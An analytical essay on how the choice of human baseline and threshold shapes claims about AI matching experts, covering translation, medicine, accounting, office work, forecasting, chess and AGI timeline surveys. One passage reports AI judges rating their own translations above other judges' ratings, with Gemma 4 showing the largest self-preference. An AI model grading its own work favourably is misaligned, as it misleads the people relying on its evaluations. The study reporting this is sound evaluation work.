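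The choice of texts can reverse a verdict. Suppose a machine makes a serious error in 2 percent of ordinary sentences and a human translator in 4 percent, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100,000 sentences, the machine gets 2,000 wrong and the human 4,000. In 1,920 sentences the machine fails and the human succeeds, so a test built only from these would give the human 100 percent and the machine zero. A test built only from the 3,920 sentences where the human fails and the machine succeeds would give the opposite result. The Last Translation Benchmark collects only the first kind of sentence, because its purpose is to find what models still get wrong.

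"Machines translate as well as professionals" and "the best model fails most of the test" can therefore both be accurate headlines about the same model, because the first describes average quality on texts that weren't chosen for a model's failures and the second describes a collection of failures. Similarly, Go programs that beat every professional lose to a trained adversary, but people are more likely to come across the translation failures by accident. Many involve slang, idioms, jokes or local customs, which turn up in ordinary messages. Others are more contrived, such as a request to translate an English sentence into German without using any vowels.

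Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of typical translation quality. They report that contributors made about ten translation attempts for each valid example submitted. Some of those attempts may have been revisions of the same text, but the figure suggests that people trying to make the models fail often needed several tries.

The models' main problem is identifying the difficulty. When Zouhar and colleagues included the contributors' rules in the prompt, the average pass rate rose from 7.3 to 89.8 percent. Sometimes the rule reveals the answer, but the increase shows that the models can usually write an acceptable translation when told what to avoid. When the models had to write their own rules first, the pass rate reached only 13.0 percent.

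Judges without the rules miss many of the same errors. Six AI models scored the translations for general quality. All six gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher average than the human translators, even though the texts were collected because the human had succeeded where most models failed. Most of the AI judges also ranked their own translations higher than other judges did. Google's Gemma 4 had the largest bias, at 28 percent of the length of the ranking, which fell to 9 percent when it checked specific rules instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and ranked its own work lower than the others did.

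People did better, but they also needed help. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 annotators fluent in both languages rate translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the human translations scored 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 77.0. With the rules, the human translations rose to 90.8 and Gemini's fell to 68.1, widening the gap from about 4 points to 23. The annotators may have overlooked the errors at first, or noticed them but thought them less important than the contributors did. The rules also favour the human translation, because the same person wrote both. Most people who use translation software have no rules to check against and often can't read the original, so they would probably notice even fewer of these errors.

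## The meaning of expert: medicine, accounting and forecasting contests

When a developer claims that an AI system performs at expert level, "expert" can mean at least four things. A licensed expert has passed the exams a regulator requires as a minimum standard. A typical practitioner is near the middle of the profession. A specialist works every day on the kind of problem in the test. The best in the field are the few people who outperform nearly all their colleagues. Someone can be an expert in one sense but not in another.

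Credentials can be a poor guide to skill. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from credentialed experts on politics and economics in the 1980s and found them barely more accurate than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of reliably good forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. They qualify by their record alone. Individual doctors and accountants rarely have such published records, so researchers in those fields usually choose experts by licence, job title or years of experience.

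### Doctors and difficult cases

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system that coordinates AI models acting as a panel of doctors. Most medical AI models receive all of a patient's information at once, but MAI-DxO first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical exam. It then orders tests, revises its hypotheses based on the results, and orders more tests if it needs them.

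Microsoft has twice made claims for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, both times based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system solved up to 85 percent of them, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The group consisted of 21 American and British doctors (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*), who were right 20 percent of the time (Becker's Hospital Review, *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*). The second set of claims appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main results.

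| Cases | Physicians' conditions | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | No reference material | 22% | 83% |
| Same | Textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency admissions in the US | Not specified | 47% | 80% |

Microsoft could truthfully say that its system was 3.8 times as accurate as doctors who could not look things up, 2.3 times as accurate when they could, and 1.7 times as accurate when the cases were also less unusual. The first ratio is the least informative, because doctors do look things up when a case baffles them. Letting them do so narrowed the gap by 14 percentage points, and using less unusual cases narrowed it by another 14, which still left the system with a large lead of 33 points.

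The doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners. 박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or teams of doctors would handle cases this difficult. The objection is fair, since nobody has shown that MAI-DxO beats such a team. But to send each case to the right specialist, the researchers would have to know roughly what was wrong with the patient, which is much of what the test measures. A patient with an unexplained illness usually starts with a generalist, who has to work out whom to call. A fairer test would let the generalists refer cases to colleagues and count the time and cost.

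The choice of cases also favours the system in another way. Each journal case has a confirmed diagnosis, but most doctors will never see a similar one. The Stack asks whether MAI-DxO is good at diagnosing rare diseases but not common ones. If 95 patients in 100 have common conditions that the system and a doctor diagnose equally well, and the other five resemble the journal cases, a lead of 47 points on those five raises overall accuracy by only 0.05 × 47, or about 2.4 points. That would still benefit the few patients with a rare disease, but it is a much smaller difference than the headline suggests. The journal cases also include few people with nothing seriously wrong, so they are a poor test of how often a system would order unnecessary tests.

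The cases were also written simulations, which give clear answers, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the evaluation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to 박. The title of Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), implies a comparison with the best doctors, but the study compared the system with generalists. Researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* consider current benchmarks inadequate for judging medical superintelligence, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026).

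In April 2026, researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess and Harvard Medical School published a study in *Science* that tested a preview of o1, an OpenAI model that was old by then. According to a summary in the magazine Reason, the model's list of possible diagnoses for case studies included the right one 78 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for physicians. On five written cases that asked what to do next, the model scored 89 percent and the doctors scored 34 percent.

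The same study also compared o1 on real emergency cases with a stricter reference group of two attending physicians, who are fully trained doctors in charge of patients' care. Two other attending physicians graded all the diagnoses without knowing who or what had made them. At triage, when doctors know least about the patient, o1 was exactly right or very close in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50 percent for the two doctors.

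These percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 cases out of 76. Assuming the cases are independent, the lead over the better doctor is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could explain, and the lead over the other is about 2.2. The emergency result is therefore much less dramatic than the first two, but it is better evidence about everyday medicine.

### The dispute in JAMA

In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla made a much broader claim in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back*, reports that they reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that AI already surpasses doctors at five basic tasks, including getting relevant information from patients, diagnosis and testing, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to give better care in "cognitive medical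 functions" than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI.

John Whyte, the association's chief executive, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the conclusion. He cited a February study in *Nature* that found most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from a chatbot. Whyte sees potential in the tools but wants a physician to govern the plan of care. Emanuel and Khosla predict that as AI improves, keeping humans in the loop will probably make care worse.

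Whyte's first objection applies to MAI-DxO, but less to the Harvard emergency cases, which came from real patients and had blinded graders. His second is stronger, because a system that diagnoses well from a complete file may still fail when a worried person has to supply the information. Getting information from patients is one of the five tasks on which Emanuel and Khosla say AI is already ahead. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, because the association represents doctors, while venture capitalists invest in companies that might replace some of doctors' work.

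The average scores of doctors and systems aren't enough to determine whether a supervising doctor helps. Suppose a system is right in 83 of 100 cases and the doctor overrules it in ten. If the doctor picks those ten at random and is right 36 percent of the time, overruling the system adds about five wrong diagnoses. If the doctor can tell when the system is likely to be wrong, most of the ten will be among its 17 errors, and each of those the doctor gets right is one more correct diagnosis. Judging the value of supervision therefore requires knowing how accurate doctors are when they disagree with the system, and few of the numbers in this dispute measure that.

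### Accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data and tests for AI developers, compared AI models with 12 accountants. Each of the four tasks was a company's month-end close, in which the accountant had to search working files for the right figures, do the arithmetic and fill in a table. They were simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's own accounting benchmark.

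The accountants averaged about 37 percent without AI. Individual attempts ranged from 0 to about 90 percent, and most took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. It cost 21 cents per scoring criterion met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

Barton's headline says that AI outperforms "junior" accountants, but all 12 were licensed and averaged about five and a half years of experience. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30 percent and a mid-level one 55. The group scored between the two, so "junior" may understate their skill. By the first sense of expert, the headline could equally have said that AI outperforms licensed accountants.

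Licensed accountants got a surprising amount wrong. Barton attributes this to the tasks, which were originally designed to make AI models fail. They contained hidden requirements that build on one another, so a single overlooked number could ruin most of a score. Suppose the final answer depends on eight consecutive steps. Someone who gets each step right 88 percent of the time will get the final answer right 36 percent of the time (0.88^8), while someone who gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time will succeed 96 percent of the time. A gap of less than 12 points in accuracy at each step becomes a gap of 60 points in the result. At work, accountants partly protect themselves from such errors by having colleagues review their work and by knowing the client's books, but the study gave them neither.

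The test therefore measured something that matters in accounting, though under conditions in which people do unusually badly. Barton acknowledges this, and adds that the tasks left out communicating with clients and knowing which questions to ask. It isn't clear which result would benefit Mercor more. The company can sell new benchmarks more easily if the old ones are too easy for AI, and according to the article, some new tasks take many experts working together for tens of hours to build. But Mercor also needs AI developers to believe that they still have much to learn from human experts. Its study was meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, and the company had to give that up because the models alone already scored perfectly.

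The speed of improvement is harder to dispute, because all the models faced the same tasks. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 exceeded the accountants' average in the spring of 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69 percent, and several later models have scored at or near 100 percent.

### Office work

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations and uses a more demanding reference group than most tests. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and completed them. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human's work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and judged one better or the two equally good.

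OpenAI reports the share of comparisons that a model won or tied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share in the first results, at 47.6 percent. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for its GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Stronger models have appeared since.

Because ties count in the model's favour, parity is above 50 percent. If graders call one comparison in ten a tie, two equally good sides each win 45 percent and each has a "win or tie" rate of 55 percent. The first result was therefore further below parity than it looked. At 83 percent the scoring rule no longer matters much, because the professional won only 17 percent of the time. The model won more often than it lost unless graders called about two thirds of the comparisons ties.

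The professionals wrote the tasks themselves and were specialists in them, which makes this a stronger comparison than one with generalists solving rare cases. But each model faced only one professional's attempt at each task. An outstanding lawyer might beat a typical experienced lawyer 83 percent of the time, so the score doesn't show how a model compares with the best. The tasks also came with complete written instructions, whereas in an office it often takes several conversations to find out what the client wants.

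### Two contests in one summer

Metaculus is an online platform where people estimate the probabilities of future events. Anyone can enter its seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup. It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

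Metaculus also compares bots directly with ten professional forecasters, whom its *FutureEval* describes as hand-picked. On questions from May to August, these professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). AI therefore won one Metaculus contest that summer and very narrowly lost the other.

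Much of the difference comes from who took part. Metaculus, announcing the autumn season, said the Cup was for forecasters "new and experienced". *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring Cup, a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd out of 1,130 people, in the top 3 percent. It also finished 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group, and everyone who beat it was in that group. Its overall rank looked much stronger because it included about a thousand other entrants, many of whom had answered only some of the questions.

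The Cup also rewards the top individual, who needs luck as well as skill. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August. If all ten forecasters were equally good, bots would take the first two places by chance 22 percent of the time. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is equal to human forecasters. He does think AI forecasters are now close to the best people, which he doubted a year earlier.

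The comparison with the Pros controls for more of this. In the spring tournament, as Metaculus describes it, ten Pros and 173 bots answered 99 of the same questions. The organisers hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. They chose ten bots to compare with the Pros by their results on other questions, which avoids picking winners after seeing the answers. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

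The teams' score depends on how much probability each gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the Pros give an event an 80 percent chance, the bots give it 70 percent, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(70/80), or −13. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(30/20), or +41. When events like this happen three times in four, the Pros win 75 percent of the questions, but the two teams are roughly level on average. Similarly, in the spring the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the average gap was only 1.25 points.

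In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The summer result was close to a tie, and its p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from a Pro lead of roughly 6.6 points to a bot lead of 6.1. At the Pro end of that range, the Pros would be giving 75 percent to outcomes that the bots give 70 percent. The summer data therefore rule out a gap near 20 points but are consistent with a modest advantage for either side.

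Individual results favour the humans a little more. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer, four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The claim about AI also depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 summer bots lost to the Pros by 12 points.

### Superforecasters from 2024

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. On its index, a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 50, and one who is certain and right every time scores 100. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for the average person.

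In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lower values are weak evidence that superforecasters still lead, and none of the p-values establishes equality. The institute calls parity likely but notes that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

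Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters usually discuss questions in teams, and the company cites a randomised trial in which teams did consistently better than individuals. So even the best forecasters' performance depends on the conditions they work in. The company's other evidence is weaker, because it cites Metaculus as saying that Pros lead in every season "by a large margin", which was already out of date when the company wrote its reply.

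Good Judgment also suspects the leading systems of copying market prices. Some questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the current price, which already reflects what many human traders believe. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* calculates that repeating the price shown would have beaten 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, and that none demonstrably beat the price. But copying can't explain the results on ForecastBench's other questions, which come from data series such as share prices and have no market forecast to repeat. On a preliminary ranking of those questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters. Machines are good at looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before, so this lead may not extend to unusual political events.

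Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, claims that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but probably not on some other types. On conditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won an election, AI systems had done significantly worse about a year earlier, and the researchers Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters. AI forecasters probably also fall short on questions about the future of AI itself, where human experts have a poor record too.

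### Claims that survive a change of expert

A claim is sturdier if it would hold whichever kind of expert the researchers had chosen. The table applies this to the main results.

| Claim | Typical practitioner | Specialist in the task | Best in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO solves difficult written cases more often | Yes, for generalists | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 does four month-end closes at least as accurately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
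| GPT-5.4 produces office work that graders like at least as much | Yes | Yes, for one attempt per task | Not tested |
| AI forecasts short-term events more accurately | Yes, for the public | Unclear, level with the Pros | No |

Only the accounting claim holds in every column, because no accountant, however senior, could have beaten a score of 100 percent on those four tasks. An accountant might have matched it, so the result doesn't show that AI is more accurate than every accountant. The result also applies only to the tasks in the study, which left out most of what accountants do with other people.

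The forecasting claim is the most sensitive to the choice of expert. The best bots have a clear lead over the public, but there is no measurable gap between them and a team of selected professionals, and the best individual professionals are still ahead of every bot. The gap has closed quickly enough that this may change within a season or two.

The medical claim falls between the other two. A 47-point lead over doctors with textbooks and a search engine is too large for a slightly better group of generalists to erase. Specialists might do much better, but Microsoft didn't test them.

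## Thresholds in forecasts

The choice of expert affects both whether and when a system reaches expert level. A forecast that AI will reach human level by a certain year is a forecast that it will pass a particular test by then, even if the forecaster never names the test. In chess, the dates when computers passed different tests are all known, and they are decades apart.

### Simon's ten years

In a November 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing. The table lists seven events that could count as a computer matching people, from least to most demanding.

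| Criterion | First met | Years after the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Win a game in a human tournament | 1967, Mac Hack VI | About 10 |
| Beat a grandmaster in a tournament | November 1988, Deep Thought | 31 |
| Beat the world champion in an official game at any speed | 1994, Chess Genius | 37 |
| Beat the world champion in a slow game | February 1996, Deep Blue | 38 |
| Beat the world champion in a match | May 1997, Deep Blue | 39½ |
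| Lose to a human for the last time under normal tournament conditions | November 2005, Fritz | 48 |
| Win the last major match against a world champion | December 2006, Deep Fritz | 49 |

Simon was wrong by every criterion that involves a grandmaster, by 21 to 39 years depending on the criterion. Only the first event, a win by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program over an average tournament player, happened in time. His exception for rules barring computers doesn't help much, since the rules weren't what kept a program of that strength from the title.

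In late 1988, any forecast of when computers would overtake people at chess, from "they just have" to "in 18 years", could have been right, depending on the threshold. The earliest answer depends on who counts as a grandmaster. Two months before Deep Thought's win, the program HiTech had beaten the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a four-game match. But the title is for life, and Denker was 74 and rated 2300, about 200 points below the rating usually needed to earn it.

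The chess master David Levy avoided this kind of ambiguity when he bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won in September 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, 3½–1½. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989. Both results were easy to judge because the bet named the human, the kind of contest and the deadline. However, they showed only when a program could beat one master rated about 2300, which was eight years before one could beat the world champion in a match.

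### Victories that did not settle the question

Surveys of AI researchers also ask for dates, but often for events other than the ones that make headlines. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 about when AI could reach 32 milestones. Each milestone went to a random subset of the researchers, in some cases only about 24 people.

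AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months earlier, so the Go question required a program to beat the best players after training on no more games than they had played. By the survey's estimate, AlphaGo had played about 2,000 times as many games as Lee. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of meeting the condition within 17.6 years, or by around the end of 2033. Neither AlphaGo's 2017 victory over Ke Jie nor any of KataGo's results met the training limit.

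The StarCraft question required a program to beat the best players at least half the time using only a video of the screen, and the forecast was that this would take six years. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals much sooner, but it received game data from the software, so its victories didn't meet the video condition either.

The poker milestone was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and forecasters gave it even odds of being reached within 3.6 years, by early 2020. Pluribus had beaten professionals by then, but at six-player tables where everyone started each hand with the same number of chips. The main event of the World Series is a tournament in which thousands of people play until one has all the chips. "Well enough to win" is also ambiguous, because amateurs have won the event. In a field of 7,000, a program ten times as likely to win as the average entrant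 would win about once in 700 tournaments. An actual win would therefore be a poor test, and any other test requires someone to judge what "well enough" means.

A short summary can also make a milestone sound harder than it was. According to the abstract, researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. The question required only translation about as good as that of a bilingual person with no skill at translating, though for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Microsoft's 2018 parity claim compared AI with professional translators, a more demanding standard, but covered only news translated from Chinese into English.

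*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares these forecasts with those from a 2019 survey. By the 2019 survey, the even-odds date for human-level translation had moved from 2024 to the second half of 2025. Researchers surveyed a year after Microsoft's announcement evidently didn't think it had shown that machines could translate as well as people.

### 2047 or 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the largest group surveyed so far, and describes full human-level ability in two ways. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could do this for every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone uses it.

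The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50 percent chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in 2022.

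Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several factors that could all contribute. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. The word "occupation" may also have made people think of physical work, or of employers actually replacing staff. Finally, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Differences between the groups of respondents are a less likely explanation, because the researchers assigned the questions at random.

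The method of combining answers can enlarge such a gap. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10 percent chance within five years, and the researchers fitted a curve through them. They then averaged everyone's curves. The headline years, 2047 and 2116, are when the average reaches 50 percent, not the dates a typical respondent gave. If 40 percent of respondents think full automation is centuries away, the average can reach 50 percent only when the other 60 percent are, on average, 83 percent sure it has happened (0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5). A few more respondents with very distant dates can therefore move the headline year by decades.

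Even with identical definitions, the form of the question made a large difference. Half of the respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years. The other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. Both methods should trace the same curve, but the fixed-year group put even odds 34 years away and the fixed-probability group 17, so the survey could have reported 2057 or 2040 instead of 2047. No one knows which method is more accurate.

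Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until high-level machine intelligence, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74 years.

### A vote as the test

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with broad human-level ability. To count, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote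 gives a different standard, top human performance on "the vast majority" of such tasks.)

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens at all, the median year was 2050. Multiplying the 80 percent by the 50 percent conditional chance gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability is 62.5 percent, which falls around 2057 if one interpolates between the experts' median and their 75 percent date of 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

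No written test covers everything people mean by AGI, and a panel vote avoids that problem. But respondents must then forecast other people's opinions, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The report first presented the average answer for "rapid progress", 23 percent, as the chance of that scenario.

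*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that this was an expected share of votes. The objection is correct. If the panel were certain to split 23 to 77, the chance of a majority for rapid progress would be zero. If just over half the panel chose it in some futures and nobody did in the others, the chance could reach about 46 percent. The institute changed its wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The critique also mentions a 2023 survey by the institute in which the wording of a question changed an estimated risk by a factor of 750,000.

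### A question about general AI

Forecasting sites use resolution criteria, written conditions that decide whether and when an event has happened. The best-known question about human-level AI on the site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". It requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it by asking difficult questions and may exchange text, images and audio with it
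- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment
- answer at least 75 percent of questions correctly in every subject of a large knowledge test, and 90 percent on average
- solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Some of the criteria have become outdated much faster than others. When the knowledge test came out in 2020, the best model scored about 44 percent. Leading models now average above 90 percent, so the required average distinguishes little between them. The minimum score for every subject could still delay the question's resolution, because a faulty answer key in one subject could keep models from meeting it.

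Passing the Turing test may depend on company policy as much as on ability, because a judge can expose a model by asking for something its developer has forbidden but a human participant might do. The car task would fail a system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot. One question writer has already replaced an older definition of AGI with a more thorough one.

Nobody has to run all four tests to settle the question. Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, has a copy of the rules, which give three ways to settle it. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every criterion, its developers can credibly state that it does, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date when the developers first described the system publicly, not the date of the decision, so a committee meeting in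 2030 could decide that the event happened in 2028.

This leaves a lot of room for dispute. A developer may have a commercial interest in making the statement, and the committee needs only two votes out of three. Users have also asked whether a system that meets the criteria should be called AGI. In a tiny market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 percent chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the system AGI. With so few traders, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people might still disagree after the question is settled.

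On 26 February 2026, the combined estimate for the question was April 2033, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. By 15 March it was September 2032, seven months earlier. That shift could mean that forecasters had changed their minds about AI in general, or only about how soon a robot would build the car.

### Two founders of DeepMind

On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. The previous month, his co-founder Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that Hassabis's estimate earlier in the year had been three to five years.

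These forecasts are about different events, though they sound nearly the same. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines minimal AGI as a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, which almost no human could pass, is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

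Legg also has a category called full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and in the same interview he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's window for something similar is October 2028 to October 2029, which would be one to five years earlier. The comparison is rough because Legg gave that estimate in an earlier interview and may have shortened it since, and Hassabis didn't attach a probability to his window.

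Their tests also leave different questions open. Legg would consider AGI achieved if a system passed a broad set of typical human tasks and teams with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point. That search is a worst-case test, which KataGo would have failed in 2022 despite beating every professional. It is unclear how serious a weak point would have to be to count. For Hassabis's test, someone would have to decide how many attempts the system gets and whether one correct derivation among thousands of wrong ones counts. There is also far less text from before 1911, so a system might fail for lack of training material.

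### Several criteria, each with dates

The forecasts in this table differ by almost 90 years, and much of the difference comes from what each group was forecasting.

| Event | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Typical people's cognitive tasks | Legg, November 2026 | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis, October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Better than humans at every cognitive task | Participants in a survey on AI progress in 2025 | Median 2030 |
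| Metaculus's four criteria | Metaculus users, March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts, spring 2026 | Median 2050 if it happens by 2100 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | Even odds by 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | Even odds by 2116 |

The figure for 2030 comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasters also differ in optimism and answered at different times, so the table can't separate the effect of the definition from that of who was asked. Separating them would require the same people to forecast several events.

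A better forecast therefore states several criteria and gives a probability for each by several dates. The numbers below are made up.

| Criterion | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks of a typical person | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Also the best work of leading scientists | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| Also every physical task | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Each row includes everything in the row above it, so the probabilities must not increase from top to bottom. This check would have exposed the contradiction in the 2023 survey if the same people had answered both questions.

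The table also gives the chance of being in a disputed period, when AI has met the easiest criterion but not the hardest. That chance is 55 percent at the end of 2028, still 55 percent (80 − 25) at the end of 2032, and 30 percent at the end of 2040. Someone who holds these views could reasonably say that in 2032 people will probably be arguing about whether AI has reached human level, which a single date for "human-level AI" can't express.

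Averaging the rows would lose the same information. If a forecaster thinks the questioner is equally likely to mean the first row or the last, the average for 2032 is 52.5 percent. That figure combines uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about what a word means, and no event in 2032 could show whether it was reasonable.

Criteria with near dates also show sooner whether a forecast is too early or too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a difficult programming benchmark to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems. The problems change over time, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the experts' forecast was probably years too late. Their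 forecast of AGI in 2050 can't be checked for a long time.

Near-term results don't always help to choose between long-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later. Much of their disagreement may be about what will follow from better benchmark scores.

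### Whether fast progress makes the choice unimportant

If AI improves quickly enough, it could meet all of these criteria within a year or two, and the choice between them would hardly matter. Some evidence supports this. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that programs took 18 years to go from above-average to unbeatable play in limit hold'em poker, but only two years to go from matching the average human error rate on an image-labelling test to halving it. In Go, the first win over a professional came less than two years before the end of serious doubt. In chess, 18 years separated the first tournament win over a grandmaster from Kramnik's last match.

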